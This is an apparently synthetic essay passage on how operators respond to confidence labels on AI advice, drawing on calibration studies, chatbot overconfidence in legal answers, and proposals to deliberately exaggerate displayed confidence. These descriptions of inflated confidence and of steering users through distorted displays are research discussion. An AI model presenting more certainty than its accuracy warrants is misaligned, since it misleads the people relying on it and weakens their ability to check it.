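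Varied answers can also help a group that pools its members' opinions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that when algorithmic advice makes people answer alike, their combined judgement can get worse because it loses knowledge that only some of them had. Control rooms gain little from this, since controllers' decisions, such as a left turn and a right turn, can't be averaged. They might still learn from near ties. If operators sometimes choose the runner-up when it is almost as good, the organisation can see how it turns out and check whether the system's estimates were right.

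The main danger is that colleagues can no longer predict what each other will do. Westin notes that air traffic controllers often work in pairs, with one handling the aircraft and the other planning ahead, and that they frequently hand over work to each other. Their training is designed to make their working styles more alike. He suggests that uniform methods may also suit flight decks better than personal ones.

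A controller might turn two aircraft slightly, planning to correct one of them a minute later. A colleague who takes over in between may not realise that a second command is due if they would always have turned one aircraft well behind the other.

A colleague who sees the same screen can usually guess what the controller will do when the advice is strong. Weak advice makes this harder, because even two equally skilled operators who use the labels perfectly will choose differently much more often. A display that leaves close decisions to the controller should therefore show the rest of the team which option the controller chose and any remaining steps.

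## When the displayed strength is wrong

The more operators trust a strong label, the more harm it does when it is wrong. Students in the vehicle task caught fewer errors in strong advice than in weak advice, and an operator with a d′ of 1.76 who used the labels perfectly would catch only about 36% of the errors in strong advice. That low rate is worth accepting when strong advice is right 90% of the time, because there are few errors to catch, but not when the advice is less reliable than its label indicates.

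The table shows the number of right choices per 100 strong recommendations when the display shows 90% confidence. The first and last operators have a d′ of 1.76. The middle operator follows right advice 91% of the time and wrong advice 36% of the time, the same rates as the students.

| How often the advice is really right | Operator who believes the label | Operator who acts like the students | Operator who knows the true rate |
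|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92 | 88 | 92 |
| 80% | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| 70% | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| 60% | 73 | 80 | 82 |

Without any advice, an operator with a d′ of 1.76 would make 81 right choices per 100. An operator who believes the label therefore does worse with the aid than without it once the true rate falls below about 72%. Because the students were cautious, they made about four fewer right choices per 100 when the label was accurate, but their caution would have protected them if the label had been badly inflated.

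### Why systems are confidently wrong

A confidence figure can only reflect the information used to calculate it. The tablet that recommended Hanover to pilots had no data on traffic, so any confidence figure it displayed would have been just as high even if the airport had been full.

The displayed strength can also be wrong when an object fits none of the categories a classifier has learned, because the classifier must still divide its confidence among them. If it has learned only "friendly aircraft" and "hostile aircraft", it may label a weather balloon 95% hostile.

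Models also do better on the examples they learned from than on new ones. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a program to predict whether a Californian earns more than $80,000 a year. It was right about 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of new people. A confidence figure based on the training data would have been about ten points too high.

The confidence ratings that chatbots give with their answers can be badly inflated. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) recorded ratings out of 10 from three chatbots on legal cases. Their accuracy fell on cases involving modern statutes, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a rating of 9 or more in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence but the fewest of these confident errors,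 so a high average alone does not identify the most misleading system. In one case, Meta AI gave a rating of 10 to an answer that overlooked a court's decision to recall an earlier ruling.

### Checking the display against its record

Engineers check calibration by grouping past recommendations by displayed confidence and counting how many were correct. Here is an invented record of 300 recommendations:

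| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 18 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of recommendations) × |share correct − displayed confidence|

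The average gap between displayed and actual accuracy is only about 8 points here, but most of it comes from the advice labelled 90%, which operators check least. That advice is also barely more accurate than the advice labelled 75%, so operators gain almost nothing by treating the two differently. A designer could correct the display by showing 72% instead of 90%, as long as future cases resemble past ones.

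Even a calibrated figure can mislead when people combine it with their own judgement. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with a game in which players guessed whether a card was red or black, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Suppose the AI shows 70% for red in 200 games and red comes up in 140 of them, so the figure is calibrated. However, red came up in 60 of the 100 games in which the player leaned towards red, and in 80 of the 100 in which the player leaned towards black. To use the figure well, the player would have to believe in red more strongly when their own hunch pointed to black, which would be unreasonable. In the experiment, the AI alone was equally accurate for every group, but the best result players could have reached by any reasonable rule was lower in groups where the AI's confidence fitted less well with their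 own.

### Errors with a high figure beside them

Behzad and colleagues tested how people respond to confident errors. They had 272 people judge the incomes of 40 individuals from facts such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone, and the other four saw a program's predictions, 32 of which were correct. The first of these four saw only the predictions, and the second also learned that the program was right 80% of the time. The third saw the program's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth saw its accuracy for similar people. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that these last two figures were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

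The first column of the table gives average scores. The others are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| | Right choices | Followed correct advice | Followed errors with a low figure | Followed errors with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 92% | 63% | 84% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
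| With confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 51% | 94% |
| With accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 96% | 49% | 91% |

Both kinds of figure helped people reject wrong advice marked as doubtful but made them more likely to follow wrong advice marked as confident. These effects nearly cancelled out, and most of the gain in accuracy came from people following correct advice more often. The overall effect is good unless following wrong advice does far more harm than overriding correct advice.

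People who saw only the predictions also followed more of the high-confidence errors (84%) than of the low-confidence ones (63%), although they couldn't see the confidence levels. The program was apparently most confident in its errors about individuals whose details would mislead a person too. If so, operators are least likely to catch an error on their own when the confidence label also discourages them from looking for one.

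Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw lessons for physicians from a study of 272 people, evidently this one. Their abstract describes showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results do not support this. On those errors, people who saw this accuracy followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions, and slightly but not significantly less often than people who saw its confidence.

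The experiment was also a poor test of the idea, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the two figures were either both high or both low. The figure for similar cases could reveal a confident error only if it was low while the confidence was high, so a fair test would need cases of that kind.

### Figures or explanations

If a confidence figure is wrong, an explanation might still give the operator something to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence figures with explanations on visual puzzles with a missing panel and on questions from the US law school admission test. Groups of 20 students each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. The table shows how often students picked the right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they agreed with it when it was right.

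| | Puzzles: errors corrected | Puzzles: correct advice followed | Law test: errors corrected | Law test: correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probabilities | 37.5% | 75.8% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| With AI's explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% |

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected 30 of 80 errors, and those shown explanations corrected 13. The difference in corrections across all the groups with AI help just missed significance (p = .055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a small network trained on such puzzles, so the two groups may also have seen different kinds of mistakes.

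On the law questions the order reversed, and this time the difference was significant. Students shown explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for those shown probabilities. Both displays used ChatGPT-5, which makes the comparison cleaner. Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, while the network had often spread its probabilities over several options. They also suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The experiments cannot separate these causes, but people can't use a probability to tell right answers from wrong ones if it is high for both.

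Explanations can also make people surer without making them more accurate. In an earlier experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then its explanation. The answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation then made them more confident in their own answers, but accuracy stayed at 49%.

### A well-tested source

An operator may also judge the strength of advice by what they know about its source. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public from nine countries. All had some university education and were 25 or under, except for a few cadets who were 26. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could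 change their answer.

The source had "undergone extensive testing and training" in the high-confidence version and was still being tested and trained in the low-confidence version. Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was correct, so the well-tested source was no more likely to be right than the other.

| Changed their answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% |
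| Public | 11.7% | 11.4% |

A summary table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Only the cadets responded significantly to the description. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable, since a well-tested system is usually better. But in this experiment the description gave no information about whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a misleading strength indicator. Because the paper does not break the changes down by both confidence and correctness, it does not show how many of the extra changes were mistakes.

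The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, where they could check the picture, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. Military training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, about the same as guessing. The estimates adjust for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

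### Warning people about the display

Few people notice on their own that a confidence figure is inflated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They were never told which answers were correct.

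| Average displayed confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Rate of misuse (wrong answers accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 30% |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 28% |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 41% |

Raising or lowering the displayed confidence by ten points removed roughly two fifths of the AI's benefit. Only 26% of the people given the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

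In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice photos. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI, and misuse fell to 32%. But participants also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly better than before. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were as accurate as before.

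The warning itself may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photos were too few to correct that impression, since an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. A more useful warning would give the size of the error, such as "when this system shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", although it would be simpler to display 70%.

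Warning people about their own trust worked no better in the Western Australian experiment described earlier, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*.

### Showing more confidence than is warranted

Some researchers have considered deliberately exaggerating the displayed strength of advice. If people respond too little to strong advice, this could make them respond about as much as they should. The idea goes back to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). In that study, people identified art periods, cities, sarcasm and income levels, first alone and then with advice made by averaging earlier participants' answers. People changed their response only about half the time.

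Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They then used it to search for the most helpful distortion of the form

displayed log-odds = α × honest log-odds + β

where an honest display has α = 1 and β = 0. With α and β both at 1, honest confidence of 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. Even a coin toss becomes 73%. The best distortion they found had a large β, so almost no advice looked weak any more. It would improve people's choices partly by abolishing the distinction that a strength indicator is supposed to show.

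The exaggeration helped new US participants on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 people in the UK, those who saw exaggerated confidence ended up more accurate than those who saw the honest figures, by 8.5 percentage points on art and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was significant for the US and UK results combined.

The experiment by Li and colleagues seems to contradict this, since inflated confidence reduced accuracy there on a very similar city task. The likely reason is how much better the advice was than the people receiving it:

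| Task | People alone | Advice | Effect of inflated confidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, art | 64% | 90% | 8.5 points better |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, cities | 71% | 87% | 1.7 points better |
| Li and colleagues, cities | 65% | 70% | 4.7 points worse |

Someone who is right 64% of the time should nearly always copy advice that is right 90% of the time, so almost anything that makes them copy it more will help. When the advice is only slightly better than the person, copying it more also adds many errors.

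Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), answer Vodrahalli and colleagues directly. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points when its confidence labels were calibrated and by only 2 points when they were not. However, they counted a label as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and as miscalibrated otherwise. No real system could label every answer correctly, and exaggeration does not reverse the labels. The result shows that people follow confident errors, but it is a weak test of modest exaggeration. Participants also often rejected correct advice labelled low-confidence, which exaggeration is meant to prevent.

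Whether people respond too little to strong advice may also depend on what the advice is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a 2025 study of lie detection, people's ratings were further from the AI's when it was more confident. With the more accurate AI, they differed by 26 points on average from a very confident judgement that someone was lying, but by only 15 points from an equally confident judgement that someone was truthful. Anyone who answers near the middle of a scale will be far from an extreme rating, which explains some of the distance from confident judgements but not why people resisted accusations more. A distortion of the displayed strength that is tuned on one kind of advice may therefore be wrong for another.

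Operators who learn from errors would be harder to fool than these participants, who received no feedback on individual answers. In the vehicle task, going from 60% to 90% confidence moved the students' criterion by only 0.3. At that rate, the display would have to show about 99.8% to move them to the best criterion for advice that is right 90% of the time. But the students saw after each mission whether the advice had been right. After 20 strong recommendations they would typically have seen two errors, and advice that was right 99.8% of the time would produce that many in fewer than one in a thousand such runs. They would soon have stopped believing the display, and perhaps the advice as well, as the people warned about the overconfident AI did.

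Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their display can mislead users and that the method is not yet suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or how people adapt over time. Fregosi and colleagues object that false confidence could shift responsibility away from the person meant to make the decision. A controller who follows advice marked 99.8% was not given the information needed to decide whether to check it, and can hardly be blamed for not checking. Li and colleagues add that a designer whose interests differ from the users' could use the same technique to steer them into harmful choices.

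Designers who think operators trust strong advice too little could address this honestly by showing the true figure, say 90%, and adding a recommended response, such as "follow unless you can see something the system has missed". Operators could then check both the figure and the instruction against what happens, and take responsibility if they depart from either.
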